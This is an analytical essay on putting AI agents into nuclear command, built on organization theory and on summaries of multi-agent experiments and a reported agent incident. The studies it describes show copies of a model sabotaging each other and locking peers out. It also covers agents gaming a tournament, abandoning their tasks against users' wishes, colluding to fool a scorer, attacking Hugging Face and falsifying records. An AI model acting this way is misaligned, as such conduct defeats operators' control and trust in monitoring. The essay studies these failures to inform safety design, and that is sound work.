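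In a nuclear command built this way, the agent at the radar station and the agent planning a response would share goals and memories, and full records of their reasoning would make mistakes hard to hide. But Dwarkesh is only 25% sure that AI firms will work roughly like this. He also expects a worse principal–agent problem between the AI executives, who would know everything, and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing. A government that owned such a command would be in the shareholders' position.

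A command of this kind might not need many subunits. Organizations delegate partly because knowledge is scattered among people who can't write all of it down. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI changes who should make decisions, because it can record such knowledge and process much more information. But a missile submarine has to stay out of contact for long periods, so a copy of the AI on board would gradually come to know different things from the copies ashore, and it might have to act without them.

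### Identical agents with different orders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three copies of one Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language on a shared machine. At first, none of them knew about the others. Copies of every model tested soon mistook the others' work for deliberate interference and began sabotaging it, for example by locking the others out of their accounts. This is consistent with Perrow's view that conflict in organizations comes from their structure, since the agents had contradictory orders but no careers to protect.

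Nuclear command contains contradictory tasks too. An agent that keeps submarines hidden would need radio silence, while one that handles communications would need the submarines to report regularly. A superintelligence would probably realize that both tasks served the same purpose, and results from newer models give some support for this. Over 120 runs with each model, copies of Mythos 5 ended 98% of their conflicts with a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

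More capable agents were not simply more peaceful, however. Copies of the most capable models often locked the others out before reaching an agreement. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a tournament between the languages, and one of them looked for a test that would seem neutral but favor its own language, much as an air force might offer to settle a budget dispute by counting bombers. The losers then kept the peace by disobeying their users and giving up their assigned tasks.

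Conflicts between copies of the newer models mostly ended within two hours. That would be quick for two government departments, but a missile warning leaves only minutes to respond. We can't infer from the experiment how fast a superintelligence would settle such a dispute, or whether it would start one.

### How teams lose a constraint

Agents can also fail while working toward the same goal. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which the most profitable answer was unethical or harmful. In ten, the agents acted as business consultants on problems drawn from real American enforcement actions. In the other two, they wrote a program to recommend news articles and a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The researchers scored the results for business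 success and ethics. On the consulting tasks, ethics meant following the published principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams averaged higher business scores and lower ethics scores than single agents. In a summary of the work, Shen and colleagues describe a bank that wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single agent declined to target the most profitable customers because it recognized this as predatory lending, and scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team proposed finding customers in poor neighborhoods and automatically offering to refinance their loans, and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

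Single agents refused more often than teams, but this accounted for only about 22% of the ethics gap on the consulting tasks. Human raters who read 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also found the gap, scoring single agents 0.72 on average and teams 0.38.

The transcripts suggest two causes: a manager agent split the problem into parts, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, left out any constraint that was not in their instructions. The officers Sagan describes did something similar when they planned a war and left its aftermath to the politicians. In a nuclear command, an agent told only to keep missiles ready might raise their readiness without considering how this would look to a rival.

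The other cause was that objections had no effect. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the concerns and then stopped including those agents in the correspondence. In one of the software runs, an agent had built a fairly balanced recommendation system, yet it approved a colleague's plan that maximized misinformation. RAND's analysts could appeal to people above the Strategic Air Command, and an agent cut off by its colleagues would need a similar way to reach someone outside the team.

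A newer model, Opus 4.5, did much better in two of the three settings. The table shows how much lower the teams' ethics scores were than those of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On the news task, the newer model made single agents and teams more ethical by the same amount, so the gap between them did not change. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for the GPT models, but this is weak evidence that teams of them are safe, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when alone and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format.

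The researchers also tested 90 consulting organizations, with 3 to 16 agents arranged in hierarchies, hubs, flat groups or random structures. The arrangement made little difference, which suggests that reorganizing the agents would not solve the problem. The choice of model mattered much more, so a superintelligence might close the gap completely, but the news task shows that better single agents do not always make better teams. These tasks also tested a conflict between profit and ethics, and nobody has run a similar comparison for military readiness and restraint.

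### Factions that follow a label

Agents may also take sides when their orders agree. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma et al., 2026) tested groups of 9 to 25 agents, from up to five model families, in simple cooperative games. In one, the agents had to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes. In another, they had to agree repeatedly on which agent to remove. Each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. The group succeeded or failed together, and no agent gained anything by supporting its own family.

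When the agents knew which family each of the others belonged to, the groups split along family lines. The researchers measured this by comparing the clusters of agents that followed each other's votes with the labels the agents could see. A score of 1 means the clusters and labels match exactly, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. With true labels, scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.53 in the election game and from 0.55 to 0.76 in the removal game. Without labels, they never rose above 0.08.

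When the researchers shuffled the labels so that every agent had a false one, the factions mostly followed the false labels, so the models were not simply recognizing members of their own family. Factions also formed when the researchers replaced the family names with colors such as teal and coral. Psychologists have long known that people will favor their own group even when membership is arbitrary. The models may have picked up this habit from human writing, but the experiment did not test this.

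The split made the groups worse at their task. On average, labels lowered the success rate from 96% to 81%, and the groups took 30% more rounds and generated 55% more text. Groups with labeled models also answered difficult science questions correctly about 10% less often. Hiding the labels ended the split, and Del Giudice and colleagues recommend letting only a coordinating program see which model is which.

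A nuclear command could probably hide the names of its models from its agents, but the agents would still have to know whether an order came from a legitimate authority, and usually which agent is responsible for warning and which for launching. These roles might also act as labels, although the experiment did not test this. The experiment used fairly small open-weight models in games of at most 30 rounds, and a superintelligence might be able to ignore an irrelevant label.

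### Seven hundred agents that organized themselves

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents formed an organization without being asked to. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to work separately on cybersecurity problems, many of which turned out to be impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most aimed to trick the program that scored their work. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

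The agents quickly developed something like a bureaucracy. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that started the message board passed its work to a successor with more computing resources as its own ran low. The successor handed out about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed on parts of these. The agents also assigned owners to shared files and created rules for pausing or vetoing work.

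Sometimes the rules worked well. When the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared, another agent hesitated to replace it without permission. It looked up what others had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and acted only when nobody objected. Another agent proposed a riskier step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and took their silence for consent. If agents in a nuclear command did the same, the others would have no real chance to use their veto. Some agents also began signing their messages cryptographically after a case of mistaken identity, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

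Sagan's subunits put their own interests ahead of the organization's, but many of these agents put the group's first. Some knowingly risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Of 533 agents already active on the board, over 90% soon joined the attack, although they recognized that it was outside their assignment. They still fit the definition of a faction, because their tasks called for no cooperation and they were loyal to each other rather than to OpenAI.

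The incident also weakens the argument that full records would keep copies honest. METR found that about 7% of the agents it examined had falsified small parts of their records, mostly as tests. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and showed little interest in deceiving people, unlike whoever altered the evidence at Malmstrom in 1962.

We should be careful about applying this to a nuclear command. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The agents that found the message board had probably been looking for ways to cheat, so they were not a random sample. But OpenAI thinks training agents to take orders from other agents helped make them so deferential, and a state that wanted its command agents to work together smoothly might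 train them in much the same way.

Anderson sees a trade-off in such training. Agents that learn to cooperate readily may collude, while agents that learn to resist each other's influence may fight or refuse correction. A nuclear command would need its agents to cooperate in carrying out a valid order but to resist each other's influence when a mistaken order spreads among them.

### How a group comes to believe something false

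The agents in the Hugging Face incident wrongly believed that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. A few had inferred this from a published paper, the rest accepted it, and hundreds of agents then worked to evade a check that did not exist. Agents in a nuclear command could similarly come to share a false belief that an attack had begun.

*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) uses a small experiment to study how such beliefs spread. Each agent sees only a piece of a hidden national flag and has to name the country. A red and white piece of Yemen's flag, for example, could also come from Austria's, but a piece with black in it could not. The agents then exchange guesses in pairs. In groups of only GPT-4o agents, accuracy was highest with 16 agents. Smaller groups more often agreed on the wrong country, and larger ones tended to split between the right country and a lookalike.

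To explain this, Pavlova and Tanaka suppose that a few agents see decisive evidence and the others copy whomever they hear from. If each agent has a probability a of seeing decisive evidence, the probability that nobody in a group of N agents sees any is (1 − a)^N. Suppose that 10% of the pieces of evidence point clearly to the right country and 5% point clearly to the wrong one. In a group of 4, there is a 66% chance that nobody has decisive evidence for the truth, so the group may settle on an answer by luck. In a group of 16, there is an 81% chance that at least one agent has such evidence, and a 44% chance that nobody has misleading evidence. A group of 64 almost certainly includes agents with decisive evidence for the right country and agents with decisive evidence for the wrong one, and neither side can persuade the other.

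A split may be the safer failure, because some agents still hold the correct belief. A command divided over whether an attack is real also has a reason to wait, provided its forces can survive. But a few well-informed agents have more trouble correcting a larger group. When Pavlova and Tanaka gave an eighth of the agents a clear piece of the flag, average accuracy improved by 40% in groups of 8 but by only about 17% in groups of 128. They warn against treating their results as conclusions about real groups of AI agents.

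Agents with the same goal may still fail to share what they know. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, while facts scattered among individual agents favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%. A single commander with all the evidence might have avoided the confusion of 1962 and 1979, but dividing that commander into several agents could bring the confusion back.

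The number of agents can change what a group decides, even if they are all copies of one model. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which pairs of agents each choose one of two words and score points if they match. Each agent remembers its last five rounds, and the whole population usually settles on one word. GPT-4o had no initial preference between the words in one pair, but the same word won in 60% of runs with groups of 3, 72% with groups of 10, 98% with groups of 100, and all runs with groups of 1,000. With other models and words, the group sometimes settled on the word that single agents had disliked. In one such case, with Llama 3.1, this happened only in groups of six or more.

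A state that tested ten copies of its command agent might therefore learn little about how a thousand would behave. Flint and colleagues stress that by "misalignment" they mean only a difference between individual and group preferences, not a conflict with human values. They simulated large populations using stored probabilities instead of running the models each time. The result suggests that the choices of larger groups may be hard to predict from small tests, but it gives no reason to expect that those groups would favor war.

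### When the checkers share a flaw

Agents that never communicate can still fail together if they have the same flaw. This is common-cause failure, which can also defeat backup sensors in human nuclear forces. Suppose three AI checkers examine every warning and order for errors, and each misses 5% of them. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same error with probability

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%.

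If a tenth of each checker's misses are common to all three, these shared misses alone make up 0.5% of errors. The remaining independent misses add less than 0.01%, so the three checkers together miss about 0.5% of errors, some 40 times more than before.

Adding more checkers with the same flaw would hardly help, as with the false-alarm detectors described earlier. But reducing the common share from a tenth to a hundredth would lower the figure to about 0.06%, even with only three checkers.

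A common share of one-tenth is probably optimistic for copies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two AI judges that came from the same base model and differed only in the random seed used for further training. Their errors had a correlation ρ of 0.36 to 0.39. If two checkers each miss a fraction m of errors, the chance that both miss the same one is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

If two checkers each have a miss rate (m) of 5% and the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.37, both would miss the same problem about 2% of the time, so each would share about two-fifths of its misses with the other. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same problem 0.25% of the time.

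Buying AI checkers from different companies may help less than one would expect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading AI judges provides only about two votes' worth of independent information. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Those correlations overstate how much the models share a flaw, because even two forecasters who both correctly give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads will always have identical errors.

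A test with right answers avoids that difficulty. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which one. A commander that decided by majority vote among its advisers would have the same problem.

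Choosing models for their differences seems to reduce shared mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 38 models and found that models that produced text in similar ways tended to make the same mistakes. Groups selected for their differences agreed on a wrong answer less often. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family. But Del Giudice and colleagues found factions in groups that mixed families, so a command with varied checkers would have good reason to hide their labels or keep them from communicating.

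None of these experiments used a superintelligence, which might make too few errors for a common flaw to matter much. It might also make errors that no weaker checker could catch, so that only its own copies could check its work. A state could not rule out a common flaw just because the copies agreed, since a shared error affects all their scores in the same way. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* shows that researchers can sometimes detect shared errors from activity inside the models, but it tested much weaker systems.

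The state could also plant errors and count how many got past every checker. By the rule of thumb used earlier for wars and near misses, if the checkers caught all 600 planted errors, the state could be 95% confident that they jointly missed at most 0.5% of errors of that kind. It would still know little about the kinds of errors nobody had thought to plant.

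## The people and institutions around a machine commander

People would have to decide which errors to plant in such a test, how many misses to accept, and whether to delay the system if it failed. They would work for the company that built the commander, the armed service that bought it, or the offices that supervised it. Sagan's theory is about organizations of this kind. A superintelligence might replace most of a nuclear command's staff, but these organizations would remain and probably have more to do.

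### What builders and buyers want

A developer wants to sell its system before a competitor does, and an armed service wants missions and money. Suppose an air force pays for a nuclear commander and trains it on simulated wars in which bombers usually reach their targets. The commander will probably recommend more bombers. This could happen without anyone cheating, because officers who have spent their careers with bombers may find such simulations realistic. A superintelligence might question the simulations, but it would need evidence from outside them. This is an inference from what Sagan wrote about armed services run by people, and nobody has observed it.

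Several organizations would probably share the work of building and running a machine commander, as they already do with AI in conventional war. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's software during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that developers of the most advanced models usually know little about how nuclear forces work, and that many of the officials and officers responsible for those forces know little about advanced AI. A fault that only someone with both kinds of knowledge would recognize could therefore go unnoticed.

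Governments may also ask for two things that conflict. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026), President Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable. Both aims are reasonable, but officials can count the systems they adopt more easily than they can measure how controllable those systems are, so Sagan would expect them to put adoption ahead of control.

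Horowitz is more hopeful. He argues that many warnings about AI assume that states will act against their own obvious interests, whereas "militaries want their systems to work". He adds that doubts about whether anyone can fully validate AI are a key obstacle to the American military adopting it. His argument resembles Waltz's claim that nuclear states have every incentive to look after their weapons, and it has the same weakness, because an organization can want a system to work and still misjudge whether it does.

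### How warning signs become normal

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had seen for years that the O-rings, which sealed the joints of the booster rockets, were eroding in flight. The night before the launch, engineers from the rockets' manufacturer argued for a delay because of the cold, but managers overruled them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision and called the problem the normalization of deviance. People break a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and they gradually start to treat the breach as normal.

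The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the method used earlier for the nuclear record, 24 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12% per flight at the 95% level. The flights were therefore weak evidence of safety, and the eroded O-rings were evidence of danger. But each successful flight made the erosion seem more acceptable, until engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe instead of managers having to prove that it was safe.

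The officers Sagan studied hid mistakes to escape blame. The engineers Vaughan studied recorded the damage openly but sincerely believed the shuttle was safe to fly. Honest records, which a machine commander might keep perfectly, would have protected against the officers' concealment but not the engineers' misjudgment.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's idea to AI companies. They describe four mechanisms and illustrate them with three disasters.

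| Mechanism | Past case | Counterpart in AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's delayed launch schedule | Commercial and US–China competition make safety work look like an obstacle |
| False assurance from success | *Challenger*'s earlier flights | A release without an incident seems to vindicate both the model and its tests |
| Structural secrecy | Three Mile Island, where staff handled anomalies informally and rarely reported them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach or sway those who decide on a release |
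| Weakened oversight | Boeing staff did much of the regulator's safety analysis for the 737 MAX | Developers write, run and enforce their own evaluations |

The 737 MAX shows how small changes add up. Boeing introduced software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down in rare conditions, then gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor. Each change was assessed and found acceptable. Two planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after faulty sensor data triggered the software.

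The same could happen to the limits on a nuclear commander. Suppose its designers allow it to disagree with independent sensors in one drill in 1,000. It disagrees slightly more often, no harm follows, and a review board raises the limit by half to avoid delaying the program. After six such reviews, the limit would be about 11 times the original, an increase no board would have approved all at once. The commander might point out the drift, but people would still have to decide whether to act on it.

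Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because they were well-documented failures, and they acknowledge that such cases can't show how often drift ends in disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry examined, including aviation, rail and nuclear power. This suggests that drift is common. Since commercial flying is very safe, it also suggests that organizations often drift without a catastrophe.

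Aviation is safe partly because outsiders investigate its failures. Barkett and colleagues recommend an AI counterpart to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which works independently of the industry and publishes its findings in full. They also want safety staff who can halt a release without being overruled by the managers who want to ship it. A nuclear command could adopt independent investigations more easily than full publication, because an enemy could learn how to deceive the machine commander from a full account of its faults.

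### Too much trust, then too little

Horowitz expects trust in a new military technology to pass through three periods. In the automation bias period, people believe the technology works better than it does and stop looking for errors. After some disappointments, they enter a trust gap, in which they still doubt the technology even though it has improved. With experience, they finally reach calibration, when their expectations roughly match its performance.

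He has evidence for both kinds of mistake. In experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitoring a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid did not report, and they followed its advice even when fully valid instruments showed it was wrong. In 2003, soldiers operating Patriot missile batteries trusted the system's identification of aircraft and fired on their own side. The trust gap can also lead to deaths. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature, which probably hurt their army's performance.

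Horowitz thinks the danger to nuclear stability is greatest during the automation bias period, when people trust AI more than they should. A small trust gap might even help, because an officer who slightly underrates a good warning system will still check its alarms. He recommends training because he and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially likely to be overconfident in it.

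A machine commander in charge of nuclear weapons might never reach the calibrated period. If it misjudges 5% of serious alarms, an officer who sees 20 such alarms in a career has a 36% chance of never seeing it make a mistake. Drills would provide more experience, but a commander could do well in drills and badly in a real crisis. The state might also replace the system every year or two, and the new model would inherit the old one's reputation before it had a record of its own. Horowitz was writing about algorithms built for single tasks, so his cycle may fit a superintelligence only loosely.

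Horowitz argues that a state's confidence in its second-strike force largely determines how much risk it will take with AI. A government that is sure it could retaliate has little reason to risk using a fast but unreliable system. In 2016, for example, the American general in charge of nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21. Horowitz thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might find automation more tempting because they feel more vulnerable.

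Russia is a harder case because it has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers and in Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, despite having a very large arsenal. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's weakness in conventional forces, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it means that other factors matter besides confidence in retaliation. He treats the claim as a question for future evidence.

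If he is right, the survivable forces Waltz favors would also reduce some of the dangers Sagan describes. A state with such forces could take its time testing its machine commander and keep people in place to question it. But if AI made submarines or mobile missiles easier to find, states would lose some of the confidence in their forces that keeps them cautious about AI.

### What is lost when nobody can refuse

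Sagan mostly treated the people in a military organization as a source of error, but they can also stop errors made by their superiors. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) explains how automation could remove this protection. Orders pass down a hierarchy, and someone at each level turns them into narrower ones. The system works because subordinates usually obey, but they can also question an order that doesn't fit the facts, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly illegal.

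Armed forces are already replacing some of these people. In the "loyal wingman" arrangement, one crewed aircraft directs several drones that do the work of pilots who might have hesitated. A lead drone could then direct the others, and a higher system could direct the lead drones. Eventually one person might command a network that carried out every order perfectly. A hacker, a leader planning a coup or a misaligned system could then take over the whole force by gaining control of the top of that network.

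Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through five people, each of whom independently has a 20% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 67%. If machines that always obey replace four of the five, the chance falls to 20%. Real officers share training and loyalties, so their decisions would not be independent, and the human chain would probably be less protective than the 67% figure implies.

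Torges finds three kinds of safeguard in nuclear command that could protect other automated forces:

- **Integrity of command** means that the force acts only on genuine orders. It relies on cryptographic authentication and on hardening the systems that carry orders.
- **Containment** limits how much of the force any one part can reach and avoids a vulnerability common to all of it, so that one failure does limited damage.
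- **Soundness of command** checks the orders themselves. It might require two parties to agree before the force acts, or let subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Authentication would stop an impostor, but not a president who gives a disastrous order with the right codes. Containment is less reassuring for nuclear weapons than for drones, because a single submarine can destroy many cities. It would also fail if copies of one flawed model ran every part of the force. Soundness of command therefore matters most when the danger comes from the top of the chain of command.

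Soundness of command is the safeguard that leaders are most likely to resist, because it restricts them, and it usually can't be introduced without their agreement. The American president, for example, can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. Leaders have good reason to fund authentication and containment, which protect their control from outsiders and faulty machines. Sagan saw a similar obstacle to civilian control of the military, which was hardest to introduce in the states that needed it most.

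Autocrats may find obedient machines particularly attractive because, as Horowitz notes, autocrats often distrust their soldiers. Robotic forces would let a few loyalists do the work of many soldiers, and would also remove many of the people who might refuse an order.

### The case against human discretion

People with discretion can also do harm, as the Malmstrom officers who rigged their missiles could have done. Even well-meant refusals carry a risk. If each of the five people in the chain had a 2% chance of refusing a lawful order to retaliate, the order would have almost a 10% chance of never getting through.

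An article from the Modern War Institute questions whether one person's judgment in the moment is better than a system that applies doctrine and legal limits consistently. It argues that people exercise control mainly when they design a system, and that supervision during operations can't reliably make up for a bad design. The false alarm of 1983 partly supports this, since Petrov was on duty only by chance. But designers also make mistakes, and Petrov was useful because he noticed one.

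A state could keep some human discretion by letting people stop a launch but not start one. This would prevent what the Malmstrom officers did while preserving the chance that someone recognizes a false alarm or an illegal order.

Waltz's argument suggests that deterrence could survive the lost reliability. If an attacker would otherwise face a 50% chance of retaliation, a 10% chance that someone blocks the order reduces it to 45%. If a chance of about 0.1% is enough to deter, that is still about 450 times what is needed. The delay would matter much more to a state whose weapons might not survive for long.

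### What governments have promised

SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, identifies only three state-led initiatives that directly address AI in nuclear forces: a working paper by Britain, France and the United States, a declaration led by the United States, and an action plan from an international summit on military AI. Even these are limited. Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the three states promise human control of nuclear decisions in the working paper but do not mention AI. The final version of the American declaration on military AI does not mention nuclear weapons, because a sentence about them was cut from the draft.

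In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House recorded the agreement in its account of the meeting, but Shanahan, a retired American general, notes that the agreement is not binding. Section 1638 of the American defense authorization act for 2025 also calls for a human role in nuclear decisions.

After Trump and Xi held talks in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that superintelligence "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The outcome of these talks is less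 clear than the 2024 agreement because both reports rest on Bessent's account, whereas the White House itself put the 2024 agreement on record.

The agreement Bessent described covers more than nuclear weapons but is vaguer. A person could be "involved" by making a decision, approving a machine's decision or watching it happen. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. In a more practical agreement from September 2026, the United States and China decided to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

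The Arms Control Association considers human control necessary but insufficient, because states have no agreed definition of it and no way to hold each other to account. It suggests a formal, ideally binding commitment by the main nuclear powers. It also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews. These are regular, independent examinations of how well a state's nuclear systems guard against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. Past reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgment remains central. All of these assumptions may fail once AI is part of the system.

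Such reviews would provide some of the outside scrutiny missing before the *Challenger* launch. They would probably do more for integrity and containment than for soundness of command, since an unsound order can be deliberate and properly authorized. Their value would also depend on whether the reviewers could delay a deployment or only report on it.

### Approving advice that nobody can check

A pledge of human control means little if the person in control can't evaluate the machine's advice. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that an operator who must approve a thousand targets in a day is only rubber-stamping them. An eight-hour shift would leave less than 29 seconds for each target. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports similar concerns from a hearing in Washington.

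A president would face very few nuclear decisions, but each might rest on a huge amount of machine analysis. Shanahan warns that AI in ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems could shape what leaders believe during a crisis without their realizing it. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, and many other systems feed information into them. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

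With disclosure, a president would know that a superintelligence had produced the advice, but not whether the advice was right. Leaders already depend on experts whose work they can't check, such as the physicists who design warheads. But they can ask other experts with different interests. Eisenhower, for example, could listen to both the State Department and the Joint Chiefs. If every expert relied on the same superintelligence, a second opinion would add little.

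People could still answer some questions themselves. A president might be unable to tell whether a pattern of signals meant an attack, but could still ask whether enough submarines would survive if the country waited an hour. If so, waiting would be safe even though the machine's warning might be correct. Human control would then depend partly on whether the state had chosen, years earlier, forces that allowed it to wait.

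Singer (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that leaders would never cede the launch decision to a machine. Politicians have too much confidence in their own judgment to give up the most important choice of their lives, and a democratic leader who proposed it would face a public outcry. Autocrats are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests by the Chinese military, none of which involved using AI for nuclear decisions. He believes Biden and Xi found it easy to agree in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons because neither would have considered giving that control to AI.

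Singer's argument is strong against the open appointment of a machine as decider. North Korea's declaration about automatic launches is the one awkward case, though officers might still carry them out. The argument is weaker against gradual dependence on an adviser. Singer doubts that leaders would blindly follow a machine against their own judgment, but in Skitka's experiments people followed an automated aid even when reliable instruments contradicted it. A leader who got all their information from the machine might be unable to form a separate judgment.

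Singer himself estimates that a president has traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and weigh a response, and that maneuvering hypersonic weapons could reduce this to less than 10. A leader who insisted on making the final decision might still have time to do little more than accept or reject the machine's recommendation.
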